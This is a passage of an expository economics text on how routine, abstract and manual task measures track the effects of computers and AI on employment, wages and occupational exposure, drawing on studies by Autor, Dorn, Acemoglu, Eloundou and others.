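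The answers suggest that people took the word in its everyday sense. About 69 percent of service workers said they spent at least half the day on such tasks, compared with 68 percent of production workers and 82 percent of transport workers. Yet cleaning a hotel room and driving a truck are standard examples of non-routine manual work. A researcher who used these answers to measure routine work would conclude that cleaners and drivers were among the people most exposed to the computers of the 1980s.

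Other survey questions can also measure routine work poorly. Agasisti and colleagues built their routine index mostly from questions about how freely people could choose the order, speed and hours of their work. Professionals score higher on that index than machine operators and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning, which is the opposite of what expert ratings and task counts show. Their finding that routine tasks have almost no relation to pay is therefore poor evidence about routine work.

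The questions about abstract tasks also have weaknesses. A beginner may need 30 minutes for a problem that an expert solves in five, and would get the higher score. Wording matters a good deal too. In an earlier survey that Handel designed, 22 percent of American workers said they often had to solve hard problems, meaning ones that took a great deal of work. That is about half the share who reported a 30-minute problem every day in the later survey. People may also exaggerate how demanding their jobs are, and if well-paid people exaggerate more, abstract work will seem to pay better than it does. Autor and Handel doubt that such differences between people explain their results, but they can't rule it out.

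These surveys also asked each person about tasks only once. Researchers can tell from the answers that two clerks do different work, but not whether either clerk's work changed when the office bought computers.

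## Employment records: who lost and gained from computers

Employment records can show how work changed as computers spread, because they go back to when few offices had computers. The US census and the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, both record people's occupations. Autor and colleagues added DOT ratings to these records for 1960 to 1998. They used the 1977 ratings for every year, so the average score for a task could change only when employment shifted between occupations, for example from typing to accounting.

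### A turn in the 1970s

Between 1970 and 1998, the average score on the 1960 ranking rose by 6.8 points for analytic tasks and 11.5 points for interpersonal tasks, and fell by 8.7 points for routine mental tasks and 4.3 points for routine physical tasks. The table shows when these changes happened, in points per decade.

| Kind of task | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | +2.6 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.1 |
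| Interpersonal | +1.2 | +4.7 | +5.3 | +4.5 |
| Routine, mental | +2.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −4.9 |
| Routine, physical | +4.0 | +1.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 |
| Manual | −3.0 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −0.6 |

Changes in routine work are better evidence for an effect of computers than changes in analytic work. Routine work was still becoming more common in the 1960s, and the trend reversed as computers spread. Analytic tasks grew almost as fast before computers spread as afterward.

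In the 1960s, about two-thirds of the growth in analytic tasks came from employment shifting between industries. A growing hospital sector, for example, can raise the national average even if every hospital keeps the same mix of staff. In the 1990s, almost four-fifths of the growth took place within industries, where computers should have their effect according to the theory.

Women's jobs changed far more than men's. Women's average score for interpersonal tasks rose from 28.1 in 1970 to 59.9 in 1998, while men's rose only from 60.8 to 63.9. This may be because women gained access to careers that employers had long kept for men, which could have happened without computers. Autor and colleagues answer that women were entering the workforce quickly, so a change in demand would show up sooner in their jobs, and that the main results are similar for each sex. But among women, the link between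 an industry's computer use and its growth in interpersonal tasks is too weak to distinguish from zero, although that is where the largest change took place.

### The industries that bought computers

Industries with more routine work generally adopted computers faster, as we would expect if computers replace routine work. An industry whose routine task share was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 stood, on average, 19 places higher in a 100-place ranking of computer use in 1997. That is a gap of about 13 percentage points in the share of workers who used a computer on the job. The relationship is loose, since the routine share explains only a tenth of the variation in the ranking.

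Autor and colleagues then compared changes in tasks across 140 industries. The table shows how many more points per decade a task score changed when an industry's computer use spread 10 percentage points faster per decade. They measured how fast computers spread in each industry from 1984 to 1997 and used that rate for every period. The 1960s column is a check, because computers could hardly have changed much work that early.

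| Kind of task | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Interpersonal | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Routine, mental | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Routine, physical | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 |

None of the 1960s figures is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the one for analytic tasks is not far below the 1970s figure, so an older trend may also have contributed. The figures for routine physical tasks before the 1990s are also too imprecise to be sure of.

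Computer use rose by about 19 percentage points per decade in the average industry. By these estimates, that was enough to account for nearly all of the average growth in analytic tasks within industries in the 1990s, and nearly all of the fall in routine mental tasks. But computer use explains only 4 to 12 percent of the variation among industries in how fast their tasks changed in that decade.

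Autor and colleagues repeated the comparison using spending on computers and on capital in general, to check whether investment in equipment of every kind, rather than in computers, explained the change in tasks. Industries that spent more on computers per worker moved further from routine tasks and toward abstract ones. Total investment made little difference after accounting for computer spending.

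### Why graduates seem to have changed so little

Computers could have changed the tasks done by people with a given level of education, or employers could have replaced less-educated workers with graduates who already did different tasks. To distinguish these possibilities, Autor and colleagues divided the workers in each industry into four education groups. The table gives the average change in each group's scores from 1980 to 1998, in points per decade.

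| Schooling | Analytic | Interpersonal | Routine, mental | Routine, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | −1.6 | −2.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| High school only | −1.5 | +3.7 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Some college | −0.3 | +3.0 | −2.7 | −2.1 |
| College degree or more | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| All workers | +2.2 | +4.4 | −2.7 | −2.3 |

Routine work declined in every education group, so the spread of degrees can't fully explain the decline. Analytic tasks fell in three of the four groups and rose only slightly among graduates, but the average for all workers rose by 2.2 points. The average could rise because graduates, who do the most analytic work, became a larger part of the workforce. This change in the mix of workers accounted for about three quarters of the growth in analytic tasks that Autor and colleagues link to computers. For interpersonal tasks, 78 percent of the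 growth linked to computers came from changes within education groups.

The link with computers was strongest among workers with a middle level of education. Where computer use spread 10 percentage points faster per decade, the routine mental score fell by an extra 2.8 points among high-school graduates and 1.6 points among people with some college. Among college graduates the extra fall was less than 0.1 points, and none of the four results for this group is clearly different from zero.

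Autor and colleagues attribute this mainly to "topping out". College graduates already ranked near the extremes in 1960, high for abstract tasks and low for routine ones, and the scale runs only from 0 to 100. A group that starts at 95 for analytic tasks can gain at most 5 points, while one that starts at 50 can gain up to 50.

Every occupation also keeps its 1977 rating here, so an engineer who stops doing calculations by hand and spends the time on design has the same score as before. The small change among graduates therefore doesn't show that computers didn't change their work.

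For people who didn't finish high school, the link with computers was also too imprecise to establish, but they scored far from the top of the scale for abstract tasks. Autor and colleagues suggest that employers could not easily move them to other tasks because they lacked the skills. If so, computers replaced some of their routine work without creating much other work for them. Their falling scores for both kinds of abstract task fit that explanation.

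### How much of the demand for graduates did tasks explain?

Autor and colleagues estimated how many more college graduates an industry or occupation employs when it ranks higher on abstract tasks and lower on routine ones. They used this estimate to convert these changes in tasks into extra demand for graduates. Then they compared the result with the demand growth implied by the two-group model of wages, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1.4. The table shows demand growth in log points a year, which are roughly percentages.

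| Period and changes included | Growth in relative demand for college workers | Explained by observed task changes | Explained by task changes linked to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–98, shifts between occupations | 3.9 | 1.3 (34%) | 0.8 (20%) |
| 1980–98, shifts between occupations | 3.8 | 1.6 (41%) | 1.4 (36%) |
| 1980–98, shifts between and within occupations | 3.8 | 1.5 (40%) | 2.3 (60%) |

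The well-known estimate of 60 percent comes from this calculation. The paper's abstract gives it for 1970 to 1998, but the calculation produces it only for 1980 to 1998 and only when changes within occupations are included. For the full period, task changes linked to computers explain 20 to 25 percent, depending on the elasticity.

Computers could explain more than the observed task changes did, because something else was pushing the other way. When examiners revised the DOT, analytic ratings within occupations fell slightly on average, although they did better in occupations where computer use spread fastest. The 60 percent figure includes the upward push from computers but not whatever caused the overall fall.

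The 40 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how much the recorded changes in tasks contributed, including changes that had nothing to do with computers. Autor and colleagues call the exercise illustrative, partly because firms decide what computers to buy and how to organize work at the same time, so neither simply causes the other.

### Growth at both ends

Autor and Dorn tracked employment in the same six occupation groups whose task ratings they had compared. The table shows each group's percentage share of American employment, measured by hours worked.

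| Occupation group | 1980 | 2005 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance and public safety | 31.6 | 40.9 | +9.3 |
| Production and craft | 4.8 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| Transport, construction, mechanics, mining and farming | 21.6 | 18.2 | −3.4 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 9.9 | 4.6 | −5.3 |
| Clerical and retail sales | 22.2 | 20.4 | −1.8 |
| Services | 9.9 | 12.9 | +3.0 |

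The best-paid and worst-paid groups each increased their share of employment by about 30 percent, while the shares of all four groups in between fell. The share of machine operators fell by more than half. Real pay grew faster in service jobs than in other low-paid occupations, so service jobs did not grow only because people with few other options accepted lower wages.

National figures can't show that computers caused this, because computers became cheaper everywhere at once. Autor and Dorn therefore compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States, which are local areas where most people both live and work. They calculated the share of each zone's workers in routine-intensive occupations, meaning the occupations with the highest RTI that together make up a third of employment. If computers were replacing routine workers, zones that started with a larger share of these workers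 should have changed more.

Areas where routine jobs made up a larger share of employment adopted more computers and lost routine jobs faster, and more of their workers without a college education moved into service jobs. In these areas, pay grew most at the top and bottom of the local wage ranking, and skilled workers moved in from elsewhere.

A zone might have had many clerks in 1980 because of a temporary boom in insurance, for example, and then lost them when the boom ended. To deal with this, Autor and Dorn used only the part of the routine share that they could predict from the zone's industries in 1950:

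predicted routine share = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment in 1950 × routine share of that industry's jobs in other states)

Suppose 40 percent of a zone's workers were in insurance in 1950 and the rest were in farming. If 60 percent of insurance jobs and 10 percent of farm jobs elsewhere were routine, the zone's predicted share of routine jobs would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10, or 30 percent. A local boom in 1980 can't affect that number. Zones with a higher predicted share still saw more growth in service jobs after 1980.

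This is stronger evidence than a comparison of national trends, but it depends on the assumption that the 1950 industries affected later employment only through routine work. A town that made furniture in 1950 might also have faced more import competition after 1980, which would violate that assumption.

### Five hundred groups of workers

Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and followed each group's pay from 1980 to 2016.

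The estimate of how many tasks each group lost to machines starts with labor's share of income in each industry. This share falls when machines take over work, but it can also fall for other reasons, so the estimate counts only the part of the decline predicted by the industry's use of robots, specialized machinery and specialized software. It then assigns the lost tasks to the groups that did the industry's routine work. Suppose a group earns half its pay in an industry that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, and does twice as much routine work there as the industry's average worker. If the group lost no tasks in its other jobs, it lost 0.5 × 2 × 10, or 10 percent, of its tasks overall.

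When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its pay fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent. A 10 percent gain in tasks from new work went with 8.5 percent higher relative pay and 26 percent more hours. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the change in pay differences between groups.

Acemoglu and colleagues also tested the older explanation, skill-biased technical change, and found that their measures of it explain no more than a few percentage points of the same changes. But the two explanations are hard to separate completely. The less-educated groups also did much of the routine work, so researchers have to decide whether to attribute these groups' falling relative pay to their education or to the work they did.

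Men without a college degree did worst over the period. In the 1960s and 1970s, real hourly wages grew by 1.5 to 2 percent a year at every level of education. After 1980 they kept growing for college graduates, fastest for those with postgraduate degrees, but stagnated for everyone else. For men with a high-school education or less, they fell at times. Employment rates also fell among men without degrees, but held steady among male graduates and rose among female graduates.

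The 12 percent fall is relative to other groups, so it is not necessarily a pay cut. If automation raised everyone's real pay by 5 percent by making goods cheaper, this comparison would miss it. The comparison also leaves effects that spread from one group to another in the unexplained remainder.

The study also could not have detected a machine taking over abstract tasks, because Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that automation removes tasks only from routine occupations, which they defined as the third with the highest routine scores. That assumption was sensible for most of the period.

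### The secretary's job changes

Much of this evidence assumes that an occupation's tasks stay the same, but secretaries' tasks changed considerably. In 1976 the Labor Department's career guide described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers so that their employers had time for more important things. By 2000 the guide said that secretaries trained new staff, did research on the internet and had taken on "new responsibilities once reserved for managerial and professional staff". Someone who kept the same job title for those 24 years could have ended up with much more abstract work, but fixed ratings would have given her the same score for abstract tasks throughout.

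Autor and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 470 occupations by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT. Routine mental scores fell by an average of 2.8 points per decade. In occupations where computer use spread 10 percentage points faster per decade, routine mental scores fell by a further 1.8 points, while interpersonal scores rose by 0.6 points and analytic scores by 0.3. Routine physical scores showed no such link with computer use. The results hardly changed when they adjusted for changes in the education and sex of each occupation's workers, so the shift was not simply due to employers hiring different people.

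These figures are probably too low. Examiners revised the ratings of occupations that covered 73 percent of employment, chosen partly because the examiners expected them to have changed. Autor and colleagues assumed that the other occupations had not changed.

Job advertisements provide a more continuous record. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) analyzed about 4.2 million of them from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words connected with each kind of task, along with synonyms that a language program had identified. Such a program treats "rn" and "nurse" as similar because both often appear near "patient" and "care".

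Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, the frequency of words for routine mental tasks in job ads fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand words, while the frequency of words for interpersonal tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83. The overall decline in routine tasks came at least as much from changes within occupations as from workers moving between them.

These changes make a large difference to estimates of inequality. Among men who worked full time, the ratio of earnings at the 90th percentile to earnings at the 10th rose by 42 log points, or about 52 percent, between 1960 and 2000. Atalay and colleagues calculate that changes in the amount of each task account for 23 of those points, but only 4 when they keep each occupation's tasks fixed. Most studies that rely on a single set of ratings may therefore miss much of the effect of changing tasks on pay.

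Advertisements are also imperfect evidence, because an employer who asks for a "persuasive team player" may be following a fashion in wording, and the same job may have involved just as much teamwork in 1960. But *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) extended the data back to 1950 and found that a substantial part of the change took place within narrowly defined job titles.

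The economist Alexandra Spitz found a similar pattern in Germany, in a study that Autor and colleagues cite. She used surveys from 1979 to 1999 in which workers described their own tasks in much more detail than the DOT does. Computer use was associated with less repetitive work and more analytic and interpersonal work. This makes it less likely that the American results come only from the habits of DOT examiners or the language of advertisements.

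Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, used O*NET to study how work changed between 2005 and 2015. They found that changes within occupations had a larger effect than workers moving between occupations.

Changes in the tasks within an occupation seriously complicate predictions of who will lose from a new machine. Old ratings can make a job look exposed because of tasks its workers gave up years ago, or safe because of abstract tasks that software has since taken over. An occupation can also survive a machine by changing, and employment counts would not show that change.

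### Trade, offshoring and the minimum wage

Over the same decades, American firms faced more competition from imports and sent more work abroad, unions lost members, and the minimum wage lost value to inflation. Any of these could have hurt the workers who did routine tasks.

Import competition falls mainly on manufacturing, yet Autor and colleagues found that the link between computers and the decline of routine tasks was somewhat stronger outside manufacturing. Their results also held when they accounted for each industry's imports and exports. But their data end in 1998, before the largest surge in Chinese imports.

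*Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) compared the effects of trade and computers across local labor markets between 1980 and 2007. Places exposed to Chinese imports lost employment, especially in manufacturing and among people without college education. In places with many routine jobs, employment polarized, both in manufacturing and elsewhere, but there was no net loss of jobs. Trade may therefore explain more of the job losses in some places than computers do, but it poorly explains the decline of middle-paid jobs across the economy.

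Offshoring is harder to separate from automation. A company that can write complete rules for processing its payroll can give them to a programmer or to a cheaper office in another country, and its payroll clerks lose the same tasks either way. When Autor and Dorn accounted for how easily local jobs could move abroad, routine work was still linked to the growth of service jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) concluded that their measure of lost tasks, the one used for the 500 groups, captured mostly automation and, to a lesser degree, offshoring.

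Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, pointed out that wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s even though computers kept improving. If computers were the main cause of inequality, it should have kept growing. The timing better fits an explanation based on wage-setting institutions such as the minimum wage, which lost value during the 1980s.

This is a good objection to the simple claim that computers raise inequality, but a weaker one to the evidence on tasks. Routine work declined faster in the 1990s, as the spread of computers would suggest. A lower minimum wage also can't easily explain why secretaries began to train new staff.

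The two explanations may apply to different parts of the wage ranking. Atalay and colleagues report that between 1960 and 2000 the ratio of earnings at the 90th percentile to the median rose 25 percent, from 1.81 to 2.27. The ratio of the median to the 10th percentile rose only 4 percent, from 2.75 to 2.86. The minimum wage mainly affects people near the bottom, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the growth in inequality in the upper half. The minimum wage could still have been important in the 1980s, because comparing only 1960 and 2000 leaves out changes in between.

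Acemoglu and Restrepo found that neither unions nor rising profit margins accounted for their results. Acemoglu and colleagues found that changes in profit margins and in the productivity of whole industries mattered less than automation and new tasks. Because these findings come from comparing groups of workers, they are weaker evidence on whether stronger unions could have prevented wages from stagnating for everyone without a degree.

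### After 2000

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that demand for abstract work rose until about 2000, then began to fall when the boom in technology companies collapsed. In their account, highly skilled workers then took less demanding jobs and increasingly displaced less-educated people who would otherwise have held them. This was already happening before the financial crisis of 2008 and became more obvious afterward. Evidence that ends in 1998 can't show such a reversal, and comparing 1980 with 2005 or 2016 would hide it.

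In the earlier working paper, Beaudry and colleagues explain the reversal by treating the results of abstract work as a stock that firms build up, like buildings or machines. For example, a company might want 100 computer systems, each of which takes one person a year to design. If it builds 20 a year, it needs 20 designers for five years. After that, if a tenth of the systems need replacing each year, it needs only 10. Half the designers lose their jobs, even though the company is using more computer systems than ever and the design work has not been automated.

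Autor and Dorn attribute the growth of low-paid service jobs to the displacement of routine workers and consumers' demand for services. Beaudry and colleagues instead argue that graduates who can't find abstract work take less skilled jobs, pushing less-educated people into even less skilled ones or out of the labor force. Both explanations could be true at different times. Autor and Dorn's fits the 1980s and 1990s, when demand for graduates was strong, while Beaudry and colleagues' could explain why a degree became a weaker guarantee of abstract work after 2000.

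The slowdown in the college wage premium is consistent with a reversal, but also with demand for graduates that kept growing more slowly. Autor and Thompson found that most of the tasks added to American jobs between 1977 and 2018 were abstract, but comparing task lists from only those two years can't show whether the additions slowed partway through.

Demand may also have shifted from one kind of abstract work to another. Interpersonal scores were already rising faster than analytic ones between 1970 and 1998, and Cavounidis and colleagues find that the later shift was toward social tasks alone. In the published version of his paper on social skills (2017), Deming reports that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labor force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but less social interaction, including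 many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 percentage points. A single abstract score that averages mathematics with management would hide most of that difference.

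## AI exposure scores: the ranking by pay and education turns over

AI models learn from examples, so they don't need written rules as earlier computers did, and they now do some analytic work as well as the best specialists. Most measures of exposure to AI therefore rise with pay and education, though clerical work and the skilled trades are exceptions.

### What AI can do with abstract tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

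Theoretical physics is further from the work that programmers once wrote rules for. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. One of them requires finding a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, reworking its equations for four dimensions and writing a program to solve them. That calculation took one of the paper's authors about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, without hints, for under $3 each on average.

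These are mostly tasks whose answers someone can check. Developers improve models partly by rewarding them for correct answers, which is harder where success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

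Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about theoretical physics, where researchers must build a theory, choose which questions to ask of it and turn those questions into calculations before they have anything to calculate. AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field, though in mathematics they have solved major open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Older task measures count both choosing a question and calculating the answer as abstract work, but AI is much better at calculating.

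### How an occupation gets a score

The best-known method comes from Eloundou and colleagues, in a 2023 working paper from OpenAI. Raters judge whether AI could at least halve the time each of an occupation's tasks takes without lowering the quality. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' ratings. The raters, who included people and the AI model GPT-4, worked from a description of what models could do at the time, such as summarizing a medium-length document, and what they couldn't, such as repairing equipment.

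The table applies this rule to an insurance adjuster, with invented numbers.

| Task | Hours a week without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize claim files | 6 | 2 | 67% | Yes |
| Write to customers | 5 | 2 | 60% | Yes |
| Check claims against policies | 4 | 2.5 | 38% | No |
| Inspect damaged cars | 15 | 15 | 0% | No |
| Negotiate settlements | 10 | 9 | 10% | No |

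Two of the five tasks pass the test, so the score is 40 percent, but the adjuster would save only 9.5 hours out of 40, or about 24 percent. The cutoff also means that a small improvement in a model can change the score a lot. If a slightly better model cut the time for checking policies from 2.5 hours to 2, the score would rise to 60 percent, although the adjuster would save only another half hour.

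Eloundou and colleagues used this method to estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of work tasks for 80 percent of American workers, and at least half for about 19 percent.

Earlier researchers used less direct evidence. Webb compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans linked the capabilities of AI systems to the human abilities each occupation needs.

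For countries outside the United States, researchers at the International Labour Organization asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, and experts then reviewed the answers. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts exposure for other tasks, then combined its predictions into a score for each occupation.

### From the middle of the pay ranking to the top

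In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It combines five outside measures. Three compare AI's capabilities with an occupation's tasks or abilities, and two draw on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The categories are relative, so an occupation rated "very high" is more exposed than most others but may still consist largely of tasks that AI can't do.

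The very high category contains 206 detailed occupations. It includes both web developers and customer service representatives, although developers do far more of what economists usually call abstract work.

The American think tank EIG (2025) divided occupations into five equal groups by Felten, Raj and Seamans's AI exposure scores. Workers in more exposed occupations earned more, were more likely to have a bachelor's or graduate degree, and were less likely to be unemployed. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* instead measured how important 16 tasks that AI could affect are in each occupation. The most exposed jobs were again concentrated among educated white-collar workers, such as analysts and engineers.

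In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared AI exposure measures from many studies and found that they converged on high-wage jobs. The shift toward higher-paid jobs began before chatbots became popular. RAND (2023), a research organization, found that occupations with higher pay and educational requirements had become more exposed to new technology patents, unlike in earlier decades.

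The table compares exposure to AI with exposure to machines that can only follow written rules.

| Group | Machines that follow written rules | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | Low | High |
| Clerical workers | High | High |
| Machine operators | High | Generally lower than in office work |
| Cleaners, laborers and similar workers | Low | Low |

The ranking has therefore not simply turned upside down. Managers and professionals have lost their shelter, while cleaners still have theirs. The middle has split, because office clerks remain highly exposed while people who work with machines or materials are less exposed to AI than to earlier automation. (Language models don't operate a lathe, but a factory may still buy a robot that does.)

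The capability scores behind this comparison are also old. BLS warns that its three theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, and that most of its sources leave out image and video generation. A rater following the 2023 description of AI would have had no reason to expect a model to solve research problems in physics. Since then models have improved most visibly at analytic work, so current ratings would probably show a larger gap between professionals and manual workers.

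### Where higher pay stops meaning higher exposure

Clerical work is the clearest exception to the rule that exposure rises with pay. Customer service representatives earn well below the average for all American employees, but they are in the highest exposure category. Construction workers earn considerably more, and many are much less exposed. Plumbers are near the bottom of several exposure rankings (Nordqvist, 2026, *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*). Software can take over a plumber's paperwork and planning long before a robot can replace a pipe.

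A comparison of countries also suggests that the kind of work matters more than income. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, used the International Labour Organization's occupation scores to calculate the average exposure of workers in 141 countries:

national exposure = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of employment × its exposure score)

A country's score is the average score of its workers' jobs. Scores run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry. Office and knowledge work accounts for 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique.

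The white-collar share of employment explains 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, while national income explains 77 percent. Part of the 91 percent is arithmetic, since each country's score is an average over occupations. But the figure rises to 96 percent when Murugan and colleagues count sales jobs as white-collar, even though many salespeople earn little. Exposure seems to be more closely related to the share of office and sales work than to income.

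Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, mainly because more of them work in white-collar and sales jobs. The exceptions include India and Pakistan, where many women work on farms or in household businesses. Women's higher exposure runs counter to the link between exposure and pay, since women generally earn less than men. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in high-income countries 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 percent of men's.

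Not every measure shows such a gap. In EIG's analysis, women and men are almost equally represented in the most exposed fifth of occupations, while 70 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth are men. The result depends partly on whether a measure ranks clerks or professionals as most exposed.

The international figures also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, which Lewandowski and colleagues' surveys give reason to doubt.

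### Does abstract work mean exposure?

An occupation's abstract score only loosely predicts its exposure to AI. Murugan and colleagues found that computer use, written comprehension, administrative work and information processing all predicted exposure well. These are found in both abstract and routine work. A clerk who files invoices and an analyst who works out why sales fell both process information, and AI can help with both jobs, though only the analyst's work is abstract.

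Interpersonal work may be harder to hand over to a model. A manager can ask a model to draft a performance review, but may still need to discuss it with the employee in person. An abstract score that combines interpersonal tasks with tasks like drafting doesn't show this difference.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared analytic and interpersonal tasks directly. They measured exposure by how companies' share prices moved when people used more AI, rather than by what AI could do.

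They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to calculate how fast AI use grew each week from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated how strongly each company's share price tended to rise or fall with that growth, after allowing for the overall stock market. They then used employment figures to convert the company results into scores for 649 occupations. An occupation gets a high score if the industries that employ it tend to do well on the stock market when AI use grows quickly.

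For each kind of task, the table shows how much higher or lower this market-based exposure is for an occupation that scores one standard deviation higher on that kind, with scores on the other kinds held constant.

| Kind of task | Difference in exposure (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Analytic | −0.17 |
| Interpersonal | +0.16 |
| Routine | 0.00 |
| Manual | +0.04 |

The figures for routine and manual tasks are too small to distinguish from zero. Those for analytic and interpersonal tasks are distinguishable from zero, but they have opposite signs and are nearly equal in size. An occupation one standard deviation above average on both analytic and interpersonal tasks would therefore have nearly average exposure, so a researcher who combined them into a single abstract score could conclude that abstract work made no difference to exposure.

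With more detailed measures, exposure rises with communication and falls with reasoning and using information. Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may expect persuasion, teaching and repair work to limit production as AI automates other tasks. If so, the people who do that work could become more valuable.

Stock prices are weak evidence of how AI will affect wages. They reflect expected profits, and a company's shares may rise because investors expect AI to replace its staff. The occupation scores also depend on how whole industries performed. Retail had the most positive exposure and health care had negative exposure, so shop assistants could score higher than nurses for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Task and skill measures explain only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in scores between occupations.

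Market-based exposure is also almost unrelated to the scores of Webb, Felten and Eloundou, with correlations between -0.08 and 0.08. This measure therefore can't show whether AI is better at analytic or interpersonal tasks.

### One slow task can hold up the others

An average treats each task as independent of the others. BLS acknowledges that all five of its sources do this, and that none considers bottlenecks, the tasks that limit how fast a worker can finish the whole job.

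Suppose AI improved until it could instantly do all of the insurance adjuster's work except inspecting cars. The exposure score would be 80 percent. But the inspections for a week's claims would still take 15 hours, so in a 40-hour week the adjuster could handle at most 40/15, or about 2.7, times as many claims as before. If inspections took only one hour, the score would still be 80 percent, but the adjuster could handle 40 times as many claims. An insurer would probably need far fewer adjusters in that case, unless it found many more customers.

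The order of tasks can matter too. If AI can do any three of a job's six steps, the job scores 50 percent. If those are the first three steps, a worker can check the result once and carry on. If they are the first, third and fifth, the worker has to take over three times and may save much less time.

### Winners and losers in the same exposed job

Even a perfect occupation score would not show which workers gain or lose. Freund and Mann (2025) argue in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that automating one task changes the value of a person's other skills. Because jobs combine several tasks, people who lose one task to a machine spend more time on the rest.

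In a hypothetical office job, half the work is keeping records and half is dealing with customers, and the pay is the average of what an hour of each is worth. Dana and Eli have this job. Fay is excellent with customers but so slow with records that she earns more elsewhere. AI then takes over the record-keeping.

| Worker | Value of an hour on records | Value of an hour with customers | Best pay elsewhere | Pay before AI | Pay after AI |
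|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $30 | $14 | $17 | $22 | $17 (leaves the office) |
| Eli | $16 | $24 | $17 | $20 | $24 |
| Fay | $6 | $26 | $18 | $18 (elsewhere) | $26 (joins the office) |

Average hourly pay in the office rises from $21 to $25, even though Dana has lost $5 an hour. Wage statistics for the occupation would show a gain, because they include Fay but no longer include Dana.

To estimate such effects for the American economy, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. They inferred people's skills from career histories in the older generation of the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, for example, they can estimate how well she codes from her pay as an engineer, then use her pay as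 an economist to help estimate how well she writes. They used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks AI would automate.

The most exposed tasks involved processing information and were common in office and administrative jobs such as financial clerk. In the simulation, people who had chosen these jobs because they were good with records left those jobs and lost pay. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people whom the automated tasks had kept out of these jobs.

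These results come from a model, not from observing what AI has done, and they depend on how well career histories reveal skills and how easily people can change jobs. But they are a good reason not to read a high exposure score as a forecast of lower pay, even for clerks.

### Able to do the work, but not necessarily doing it

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most exposure scores leave out costs, laws and social attitudes, which affect how quickly employers adopt AI. A hospital may require a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis that a model could make alone. In practice, AI use at work is "widespread but shallow", according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

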